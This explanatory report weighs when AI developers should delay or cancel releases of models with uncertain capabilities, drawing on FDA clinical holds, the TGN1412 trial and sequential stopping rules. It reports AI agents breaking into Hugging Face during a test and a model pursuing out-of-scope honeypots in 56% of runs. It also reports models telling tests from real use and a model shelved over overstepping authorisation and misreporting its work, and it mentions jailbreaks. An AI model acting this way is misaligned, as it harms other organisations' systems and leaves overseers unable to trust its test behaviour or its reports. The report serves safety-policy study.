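# Criteria for halting or delaying the release of AI models whose capabilities are not yet understood

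## What does it mean to hold back a model that is not yet understood?

A hold is a decision to delay, restrict or cancel the release of an AI model. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decide whether to hold each model when they finish training it, usually before they know everything it can do. Some holds are final. For example, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

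A developer has trained a model and run some tests, but the results are incomplete or conflicting. Someone must choose between releasing the model, releasing it to a limited group, testing it for longer, and cancelling it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes common practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). One team tests the model, and a separate decision-maker has the authority to approve or reject its release and takes formal responsibility for the remaining risk. For a model near a worrying level of ability, an assessment of particular dangerous skills takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The decision-maker may therefore have two weeks of evidence about a model that a very large number of people will use for months.

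Governments face a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes it as an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

### Why a developer does not know what its model can do

A developer trains a model on a very large body of data rather than programming each ability, and abilities that nobody specified emerge along with the ones the developer wanted. The main way to find these unspecified abilities is to give the model tasks and look at the results.

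Those results depend on elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do. A model may fail a task when a tester asks a plain question, but succeed when the tester rewords it, connects a web browser, or allows many attempts or more computing time per answer. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on a dangerous task may reflect that training rather than the model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum explains that some developers therefore keep a test version that refuses less, sometimes with extra training in the area of concern. Attackers can often get past refusals with trick prompts ("jailbreaks") or cheap retraining.

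The Forum's standard for sufficient effort is what a relevant adversary could realistically achieve with its resources, which leaves much to judgement. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than it will have in later use. They also note that small differences in prompt wording can change the result.

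Elicitation continues after release, with far more people taking part. Techniques outside the company often improve quickly once a new model is available, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, an ability that can't be elicited at launch may become accessible months later. Someone may also combine the model with another that is strong where it is weak, which tests of single models don't cover. Bengio and colleagues point out that customers use the same model in healthcare, finance, education and many other fields, which makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult.

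*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how people might lose control of AI, defines two sets: $K_{relevant}$, the capabilities and behaviours that matter in the settings under assessment, and $K_{assessed}$, those that tests have adequately characterised. The developer decides whether to release the model without knowing what lies in $K_{relevant}$ but outside $K_{assessed}$. This gap can grow even if the model does not change. For example, if a customer lets an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) make payments or install programs, abilities that nobody tested begin to matter.

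### The stages at which a hold can bite

Release is usually a series of steps, and a developer can stop at any of them.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The research team | Yes: it can pause the run or discard the result |
| Internal deployment | Staff and the company's own AI agents | Yes: it can switch the model off |
| Selected partners | Outside testers, chosen customers, government agencies | Yes: it can revoke their access |
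| General access | Anyone with an account, through the developer's servers | Mostly: it can withdraw the model, but it cannot recall what users have already made with it |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy, on their own machines | No |

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot control those copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that because publication cannot be undone, every action before release matters more.

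In a staged release, the developer moves through the stages one at a time and decides before each whether to proceed. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it cancelled, to a limited set of organisations, and paying subscribers and outside software developers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

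Switching off a model can be easy, but it does not undo harm the model has already caused. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not publicly named, played a key role in the attack and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. A hold on public release would not have prevented the break-in, which happened during testing.

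Holds at the early stages therefore matter more than their low profile suggests. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that after the Hugging Face incident it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Such openness about the early stages is unusual. Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about public releases.

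Even at the reversible stages, being able to pull back a model protects against only some kinds of harm. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a developer who can quickly modify a deployment can gather evidence and still intervene. This helps when harm builds up gradually, but does little when the first sign of trouble is a disaster.

### Shown, ruled out or unresolved

For any given capability, a developer may have shown that the model has it, ruled it out by showing with stated confidence that the model lacks it, or done neither. In the third case, the capability is unresolved. Most hard decisions about holds concern unresolved capabilities.

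On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in the company's safety policy. The level is a capability threshold, a degree of ability at which a developer requires stronger protections. Roughly, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

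The evidence for that conclusion varied in quality. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that test material may have been in the training data. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. The expert-led trials probably provided the strongest evidence. In one, Astra built a chain of attacks that broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

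One working attack is enough to show that a model can produce one, but failed attempts do not show that it cannot unless the testers also have reason to think a capable model would have succeeded. That requires strong elicitation, realistic tasks and enough attempts. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws.

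Developers can still rule out a dangerous capability, and the Frontier Model Forum describes two common arguments for doing so. One is that the new model consistently scores below an older model that the developer has already judged safe. The other is that the model lacks a skill an attacker would need, for instance because novices who use it still perform far below experts on the crucial laboratory steps. The Forum suggests that developers treat results as valid for a limited time, because methods for eliciting capabilities keep improving.

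Delaying a model's release is useful only if time can reduce the doubt about its capabilities. More trials will help if testers ran too few, and better tools will help if the ones they used were poor. But for legal and safety reasons, testers often can't fully test whether a model can help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, so they use harmless substitutes. Doubt about how well a substitute matches the real task may remain however long they test.

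Developers who lack an answer can respond in different ways. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a capability, such as refusal training, monitoring or limits on access. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

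### Stopping rules and readiness criteria

How a developer responds to ambiguous evidence depends on whether it uses a stopping rule or a readiness criterion. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which testing, training or release must stop, so work continues unless there is evidence of a problem. A readiness criterion is a condition that the developer must show has been met before release, so ambiguous evidence delays the release.

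Suppose a developer decides that a model that can break into at least 10% of well-protected systems is too dangerous to release with ordinary safeguards. Testers try the model on 20 such systems, and it breaks into one. The observed rate is 5%, but with so few trials, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

- *Stopping rule: halt the release if the tests show a rate of 10% or more.* They have not shown that, so the release goes ahead.
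- *Readiness criterion: release the model once the tests show a rate below 10%.* They have not shown that either, so the release waits. If the model had no further successes, the testers would need to try 54 systems in all before the top of the interval fell below 10%.

The two rules also create different incentives for testing. A developer bound only by the stopping rule can make a halt less likely by running fewer tests, whereas under the readiness criterion, running too few tests delays the release. Neither rule corrects for weak elicitation, because the interval accounts only for chance. If the testers gave the model poor tools, its success rate with good ones could be well above 25%.

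Wording can make a stopping rule stricter. If the trigger is "we cannot rule the capability out", ambiguous evidence is enough to stop work, and the rule works much like a readiness criterion. In its August decision on Astra, OpenAI likewise treated an unresolved capability as sufficient reason to pause internal activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

Explicit readiness criteria exist at several stages. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold in August until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. For Astra and similar models, it also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start to use it. For downloadable weights, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying release to concrete, testable safety criteria and deferring it wherever the developer cannot show that release is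 safe. The case for a readiness criterion is strongest for such weights, because a developer who finds a problem after publishing them cannot withdraw the copies already downloaded. A stopping rule is more defensible for a hosted service, provided that the harm would be noticeable early and grow slowly.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A developer may be as unsure of a model's propensity (what it tends to do when it has the choice) as of its capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that proving a system can complete a task does little to establish when it will attempt it.

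A model can be more capable than an earlier one yet less likely to go beyond its assignment. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity test involved and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems that were outside the assignment. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the break-in, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger hacker, never did. Both models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the figures show the models' own tendencies under test conditions, not how often they would do this in normal use.

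Testing for propensity requires a different method from testing for capability. Evaluators testing a capability can coach the model and take the best result from many attempts, because a single success proves the capability. A propensity is how often a model does something without being pushed, so coaching would spoil the test. That frequency may also change with the setting. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use.

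The distinction affects which kind of hold makes sense. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's stated objections to GPT-6.1 Astra concerned propensity, meaning whether the model stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its own work. Restricting access to vetted partners is a reasonable response to the fear that criminals will exploit a capability. It does much less about a model that oversteps its instructions, because that can happen when a well-meaning partner is using the model, or inside the company that built it.

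## How do drug regulators decide when a product may go ahead?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may test a new drug on people and, years later, sell it. A first trial may begin unless the FDA objects within 30 days, which works much like a stopping rule. The company may sell the drug only after the FDA approves it, so approval is a readiness criterion.

Until 1962, a company could also start selling a new drug automatically once a fixed period, usually 60 days, had passed without an FDA objection. In September 1960, the company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept sending the application back, which restarted the waiting period. She did not yet know about the worst danger, because doctors connected thalidomide with severe birth defects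 only in late 1961. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

### What a company must show at each gate

After testing a drug in the laboratory and on animals, the company or institution responsible for the trial (the sponsor) sends the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). Federal rules (eCFR, *Investigational New Drug Application*) require the application to include the animal results, manufacturing details, any earlier experience with the drug in humans and the trial plan. An independent ethics board must also approve the trial.

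| Gate | What the sponsor must show | What happens if the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First trial in people | Laboratory and animal data make the trial reasonably safe | The trial may begin after 30 days |
| Later trials of the same drug | The plan is safe and can meet its stated aims | The trial may begin once the FDA has the plan and the ethics board has approved it |
| Sale | The drug works, and its benefits outweigh its risks | The sponsor may not sell the drug |
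| After approval | The sponsor must report harms and finish any required studies | Sale continues |

Phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 80 people and examine side effects at increasing doses and how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials usually involve several hundred to several thousand people and provide most of the evidence for weighing benefits against risks.

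Even a large phase 3 trial can miss a rare harm. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. The sponsor must therefore keep reporting side effects after approval, and must report those that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days. The FDA can order further studies, require new warnings or begin withdrawing approval, but the drug can stay on the market unless the agency acts.

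### Clinical holds

A clinical hold is an FDA order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that is under way. Under 21 CFR 312.42, the FDA may put a phase 1 trial on hold if it finds that:

- participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the investigators lack the training and experience to run the trial;
- the investigator brochure, which informs the trial's doctors about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
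- the application does not contain enough of the required information to assess the risks to participants; or
- a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children because of possible harm to fertility or offspring (with some exceptions).

The same grounds apply in phases 2 and 3, where the FDA may also stop a trial whose design clearly cannot meet its objectives.

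The FDA can put a trial on hold solely because it has too little information, without showing that the drug is dangerous. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives the example of a product whose impurities the sponsor has described too poorly for anyone to assess the hazard. But the sponsor does not have to remove all doubt about what the drug will do in people, since the trial exists to reduce that doubt. The amount of information required depends on the drug's novelty, its known or suspected risks, earlier research and the phase of the trial.

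A full clinical hold stops every trial under an application, while a partial hold stops only some trials or part of one (Pink Sheet, *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*, 2018). If a trial is already under way, new participants cannot receive the drug, and existing participants normally stop taking it unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them.

The FDA usually tries to settle the problem before issuing a hold. In guidance from 2000, it wrote that discussion resolves most potential holds, particularly those about inadequate monitoring of patients. Once a hold is in place, the sponsor must answer every deficiency the FDA has listed. The FDA then has 30 days to reply, but if it misses that deadline, the trial still may not proceed. By contrast, a first trial that is not on hold may start if the FDA does not respond. The sponsor can appeal a hold, and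 if all its trials stay on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive.

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. Problems with manufacturing were the most common reason for a hold, followed by problems with the trial plan and then the animal safety data. According to FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?*, the agency did the study partly because people concerned with rare diseases thought drug development was too slow. The study found no substantive difference in hold rates between rare and common diseases.

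Counts that are not limited to new applications are higher and have risen. The FDA issued 747 holds in 2022, compared with an average of 557 a year from 2011 to 2016. Part of the increase is due to a growing number of trials, but between 2014 and 2021 holds rose by 66% while trial applications rose by only 43%.

### Choosing the first human dose

Nobody knows how people will respond to a new drug, so the sponsor starts with a dose that it expects to be well below the harmful range. The usual calculation, which the FDA described in 2005 guidance, begins with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. The sponsor adjusts this dose for differences in body size and divides the result by a safety factor, normally at least 10.

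Investigators then raise the dose in small groups. Many cancer trials use the "3+3" design. Before the trial begins, the investigators define a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect severe enough to count against a dose. They give three patients the starting dose and apply these rules:

- If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next group gets a higher dose.
- If one has it, three more patients get the same dose, and the investigators go higher only if none of the new patients has it.
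- If two or more patients at a dose have it, escalation stops.

Suppose the planned doses are 10, 20, 33 and 50 mg. At 10 mg, none of the three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity. At 20 mg, one of three has one, but none of the next three given that dose does, so the trial moves to 33 mg. Two patients have one at 33 mg, so escalation stops before anyone receives 50 mg. The investigators take 20 mg as the maximum tolerated dose.

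If $p$ is the true chance that a patient has a dose-limiting toxicity at a given dose, the probability that the trial moves beyond that dose is

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 \times (1-p)^3.$$

A dose passes if none of the first three patients has the severe side effect, or if one does and none of the next three do. A dose that severely affects half of patients has a 17% chance of passing, while a dose that affects only one in ten has a 9% chance of stopping the trial. Small groups limit how many people a bad dose can hurt, but they provide little evidence of how safe a dose is. With no bad reactions in three patients, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0% to 71%.

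### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped to use against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell, through the CD28 receptor. In animals, it had mainly activated the T cells that restrain immune reactions.

Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. Adjusting for body size gave a human equivalent of about 16 mg/kg, and a safety factor of 10 would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, 1/500 of the monkeys' dose, which looked very cautious by the usual method.

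The UK medicines regulator approved the trial in January 2006. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes what the reviewers knew. TeGenero had acknowledged that the antibody might trigger a large release of cytokines, the immune system's signalling proteins, but considered the risk low. The regulator's medical assessor did not question the use of healthy volunteers, the short gaps between doses or the plans for treating such a reaction. The ethics committee asked about payments to volunteers and screening for infections, but not about the plan to give eight people infusions within two hours.

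On 13 March 2006, at a private trials unit in London's Northwick Park Hospital, six men received the antibody TGN1412 and two received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions began at 8 a.m., ten minutes apart, and that all six men had received the drug by about 9 a.m. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, followed by back pain, vomiting and fever. After about four hours, blood pressure fell in all six. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys and abnormal blood clotting.

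TeGenero had promised to monitor cytokine levels closely, but an outside laboratory analysed the blood samples eight hours after infusion, too late to help the doctors as the reaction developed. All six men survived after intensive care, though two needed prolonged organ support. *Living in LALA land?*, a later review of antibody research, notes that some suffered permanent injury. TeGenero filed for insolvency that July after concluding that the trial had made it impossible to attract investment, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007).

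The main explanation for why the monkeys stayed well is that their effector memory T cells, the type of cell that drove the reaction in the volunteers, do not carry CD28, according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*. A larger safety factor would have helped only by luck, because the animals lacked the response that mattered. However, the review article *TGN1412* argues that a small cytokine release in the monkeys should have prompted more caution and that TeGenero had done too few tests on human cells. After the trial, researchers reproduced the cytokine release by fixing the antibody to a surface before exposing human white blood cells to it, as they reported in *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*.

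The British government appointed an expert group, led by the immunologist Gordon Duff, that made 22 recommendations. For similar high-risk drugs, it advised giving the first dose to one person and waiting long enough for a reaction to appear, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. At Northwick Park, a wait of several hours would probably have spared five of the six men. Many trials now begin with two "sentinel" participants, one on the drug and one on a placebo.

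The group also endorsed a different way to choose the starting dose, according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. A sponsor uses tests on human cells as well as animal data to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, rather than working down from a dose that did not harm animals. That lowest dose is called the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). In *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma*, MABEL gave a starting dose for one cancer antibody 1,040 times lower than the researchers would have reached from their animal data with a safety factor of 10. They expected it to occupy 0.17% of the target receptors, whereas the TGN1412 dose had occupied about 90%. Starting this low means that reaching the higher dose takes about ten doublings, and patients in the early groups may receive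 too little of the drug to benefit.

The Royal Statistical Society recommended treating any first-in-class drug as high-risk and not testing high-risk doses on healthy volunteers. Novelty alone would then justify more caution. The Society also wanted trial plans to justify the interval between participants and state how long safety results would take.

Dosing one person first does not protect against harms that build up over repeated doses. In a trial in Rennes, France, in January 2016, volunteers took the experimental drug BIA 10-2474 every day. One man in the highest-dose group went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day, and the others in his group received another dose the next morning. He died, and four of the others had neurological problems or abnormal brain scans. The investigators needed a rule to stop dosing while they found out what had happened to him.

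### Weighing benefits against risks

To sell a drug, the sponsor must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug has its claimed effect. Regulators long interpreted the law as requiring two well-controlled trials, but in 1997 Congress allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence. The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 makes the one-trial option routine, though not an explicit default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance For Drugs* (2026).

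A drug that works can still be rejected because of its risks. FDA's draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that every drug has adverse effects, so "safe" means that its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. A drug with greater risks may need both a larger benefit and stronger evidence of it. Side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill may be acceptable in a drug that extends the lives of people with cancer.

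The sponsor does not have to explain how the drug works. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and its label still describes the mechanism as unknown. If a drug's mechanism is unknown, federal labelling rules require the label to state this. A controlled trial can show that patients do better on a drug than on a placebo without showing why.

Knowledge of the mechanism matters more when there are few outcomes to measure. In February 2026, the FDA proposed giving more weight to evidence that a treatment corrects the known cause of a genetic disease when the disease is so rare that a conventional trial may be impossible (Mondaq, *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). Human evidence was also scarce for TGN1412, but the theory of how it would act was wrong. The Royal Statistical Society suggested that the root cause may have been a failure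 to investigate why the antibody seemed to favour one set of T cells when most T cells carry its target.

The FDA can also approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, a sponsor can rely on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure such as tumour shrinkage or the level of virus in the blood. The surrogate must be reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and the sponsor normally has to confirm that benefit in a later trial.

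Confirming a drug's benefit can take many years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 because women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. In a larger trial reported in 2019, the drug neither reduced premature births nor improved the babies' health. The FDA withdrew approval in 2023.

For some dangerous drugs, the FDA permits sale but restricts distribution. It approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors, pharmacies and patients registered and that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests. The drug was as dangerous to a fetus as it had been in 1960, but regulators now knew the danger and could design restrictions to limit it.

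### Harmful approvals and harmful delays

Some drugs turn out to be more dangerous than the trials before approval suggested. The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

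Safety problems often emerge after a drug is approved, but they rarely lead to its withdrawal. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them (32%), the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew the drug for safety reasons, or the FDA added its most serious type of warning or issued a safety communication. Only three drugs were withdrawn. Problems were more common among drugs with accelerated approval and those approved close to a review deadline. This suggests that limited evidence and time pressure make safety problems more likely, although drugs for severe diseases may be riskier anyway.

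The harm from delay is harder to see, because nobody can identify the patients whom an unavailable drug would have saved. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* examined 302 applications for new drugs submitted from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved half on first submission and another 71 after resubmission, with a median delay of 435 days. The delay was partly useful, since some sponsors used it to resolve real doubts about the dose or the safety data.

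Fedratinib, a drug for the bone marrow cancer myelofibrosis, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a delay was a mistake. The FDA put its trials on hold in 2013 after some patients showed signs of a serious brain disorder caused by vitamin B1 deficiency, and the original sponsor abandoned the drug. Another company reviewed the cases and persuaded the FDA to lift the hold in 2017. The FDA approved fedratinib in 2019 with a prominent warning about the disorder. Patients lost years of access to a useful drug, but the risk was serious enough that doctors now check vitamin B1 levels before and during treatment.

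The FDA now argues that fear of holds slows early research. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), senior official Karim Mikhail writes that sponsors submit more data than necessary to avoid a hold. He compares phase 1 trials that "may take up to two years" in the United States with nine months in China, but this exaggerates the gap by comparing a worst case with a typical one. In BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out*, Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, says that most early delays arise at the hospitals and clinics that run trials.

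Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, tried to compare the harm from delaying useful drugs with the harm from approving unsafe ones. They studied a 1992 law that lets the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to review drugs faster. They estimated that earlier access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. They calculated the gain by converting economic value into years of life rather than by counting lives saved, and their figure for the loss leaves out harmful drugs that stayed on the market. The estimate supports hiring more reviewers to reach decisions sooner, but it does not show that the FDA should accept weaker evidence.

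## How do clinical trials decide in advance when to stop?

Results of a large drug trial arrive patient by patient, often over several years. The FDA can stop a trial with a clinical hold, but the sponsor also needs its own stopping rules, because early results may already answer the trial's question. *Lecture 4* (2023), from a University of Washington course on clinical trials, describes a trial that compared the drug AZT with a placebo for preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The investigators planned to follow 636 mothers and infants. After 363 births, 13 infants in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group. Giving more mothers a placebo after such results is hard to justify.

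The more often investigators check a trial's results, the more likely they are to find an impressive difference that is due to chance. Statisticians therefore write the stopping rule before the trial begins.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Investigators usually summarise a comparison with a test statistic, $Z$, which is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce). If a drug has no effect, an investigator who tests once, at the end, and claims an effect whenever $Z$ is outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 has about a 5% risk of a false positive.

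Suppose the investigator instead tests at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as $Z$ leaves the range. The risk of a false positive rises to 14.2%, because each test is another chance for random variation to push $Z$ outside the range, and the trial then stops before data from later patients can correct the error. The risk is 8.3% with two tests, 19.3% with ten and 24.8% with twenty. With no limit on the number of tests, a false positive is eventually certain.

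Testing five separate groups of patients would carry a higher risk of a false positive, $1 - 0.95^5$, or 22.6%. Repeated looks at one trial raise the risk less because each look includes all the earlier patients. If $s$ and $t$ are the fractions of the planned data available at an earlier and a later look, the correlation between the two values of $Z$ is $\sqrt{s/t}$. With five equally spaced looks, this correlation is 0.45 between the first and fifth but 0.89 between the fourth and fifth, so the fifth result is usually close to the fourth.

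The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes 10,000 simulated trials of a useless treatment. With ten checks of the data at the usual 5% threshold, 19% of the trials produced a false positive. Using a stricter threshold at every check reduced this to 5%.

### Setting the boundaries

In a group sequential design, investigators analyse the results after each successive group of patients. A statistician chooses a boundary $c_k$ for each look $k$ so that, if the drug has no effect,

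$$P(|Z_k| \ge c_k \text{ at any look}) = 0.05.$$

Many sets of boundaries meet this condition. They differ in how easily a trial can stop early and how strong the evidence must be at the end.

Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that the boundary should be the same at every look. For five looks it is 2.413, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0158 (the p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the drug does nothing). Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that starts very high and falls. For five looks, the formula is

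$$c_k = 2.040\sqrt{5/k}.$$

The Haybittle–Peto rule, the oldest of these rules, requires a p-value below 0.001 to stop at any interim look and leaves the final test at about the usual 0.05. This raises the overall risk of a false positive slightly above 5%. A stricter version lowers the final threshold by 0.001 for each interim look, to 0.046 in a trial with four interim looks and a final test.

Gordon Lan and David DeMets took a more flexible approach in 1983. Instead of fixing the boundaries, the statistician fixes how much of the permitted false-positive risk the trial may have "spent" by the time a fraction $t$ of the data is in. A popular spending function, for a risk of 2.5% in each direction, is

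$$\alpha^*(t) = 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{2.241}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This function spends 0.04% by the second of five even looks, 0.4% by the third, 1.2% by the fourth and the full 2.5% by the end. The statistician then works out the boundary at each look from the amount newly available. The results are close to O'Brien and Fleming's.

| Look | Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto | Lan–DeMets (function above) |
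|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.29 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.29 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.29 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 | 2.03 |

With a spending function, the looks do not have to fall at exact points. Suppose a trial will end after 200 deaths, and its monitors meet after 58 and 110. The same function gives boundaries of 4.00 and 2.81 for those meetings and 1.97 for the end. However, the timing must not depend on the results. Calling an extra meeting because the drug seems to be working undermines the calculation.

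The choice of rule can determine whether a trial stops early. In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 patients with five planned looks, each group has 200 patients at the second look, and 38 have died on the drug compared with 60 on the placebo. The death rates are 19% and 30%, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 percentage points, and $Z$ is 2.56. The trial would stop under Pocock's rule, and the investigators would announce that the drug saves lives, but it would continue under any of the other three rules.

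Under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a trial stops early only if one group's lead is so large that the final $Z$ would still pass 2.04 even if the remaining patients showed no difference between the groups. The drug's lead in the example is too small, because if the other 600 patients died at the same rate in both groups, $Z$ would end at about 1.6, which would not count as evidence of an effect.

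Pocock's rule makes early stopping easier but sets a stricter threshold for the final analysis, where a p-value of 0.03 does not count as significant. Pocock now recommends against it. The rule also requires a trial to be able to enrol more patients to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. In one of the University of Washington examples, a trial with no interim looks needs 165 patients per group. With four looks in all, it needs 168 under an O'Brien–Fleming-type rule and 195 under a Pocock-type rule.

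Those are maximum sizes, though, and a Pocock trial often stops earlier. The calculations in *Sequential methods and trial protocols* imply that, with three looks and a drug that works as well as hoped, a Pocock trial uses on average 72% of the patients that a trial without interim looks would need, and an O'Brien–Fleming trial uses 80%. The better argument for high early boundaries is that early data are less trustworthy. Staff may still be learning the procedures, and few patients have taken the drug long enough to reveal its side effects.

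The Haybittle–Peto rule is easy to apply but can give odd results because its boundary drops sharply at the end. A $Z$ of 3.1 at the fourth look is not enough to claim an effect, but the investigators can claim one if the evidence then weakens and $Z$ falls to 2.0 at the final look.

### Stopping for futility

A trial can also stop because it has little chance of succeeding. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result given the data so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. It is

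$$CP = \Phi\left(\frac{z\sqrt{t} + \theta(1-t) - c}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right),$$

where $z$ is the current test statistic, $t$ is the fraction of the data already in, $c$ is the final boundary, and $\theta$ is the value of $Z$ that the whole trial would be expected to produce if the assumption is right. The term $z\sqrt{t}$ is the evidence collected so far, and $\theta(1-t)$ is what the remaining patients should add.

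A trial of a new hepatitis B drug plans for 250 patients in each group. With 44% of the data in, patients on the new drug are doing slightly worse than those on the standard one, and $z$ is −0.36. The designers had hoped for an effect that would give a $\theta$ of 3. Conditional power is still 25% if the drug has that effect, but only 0.2% if it is no better than the standard one. Investigators commonly consider stopping when conditional power under the original assumption falls below 10% to 20%, so this trial would probably continue.

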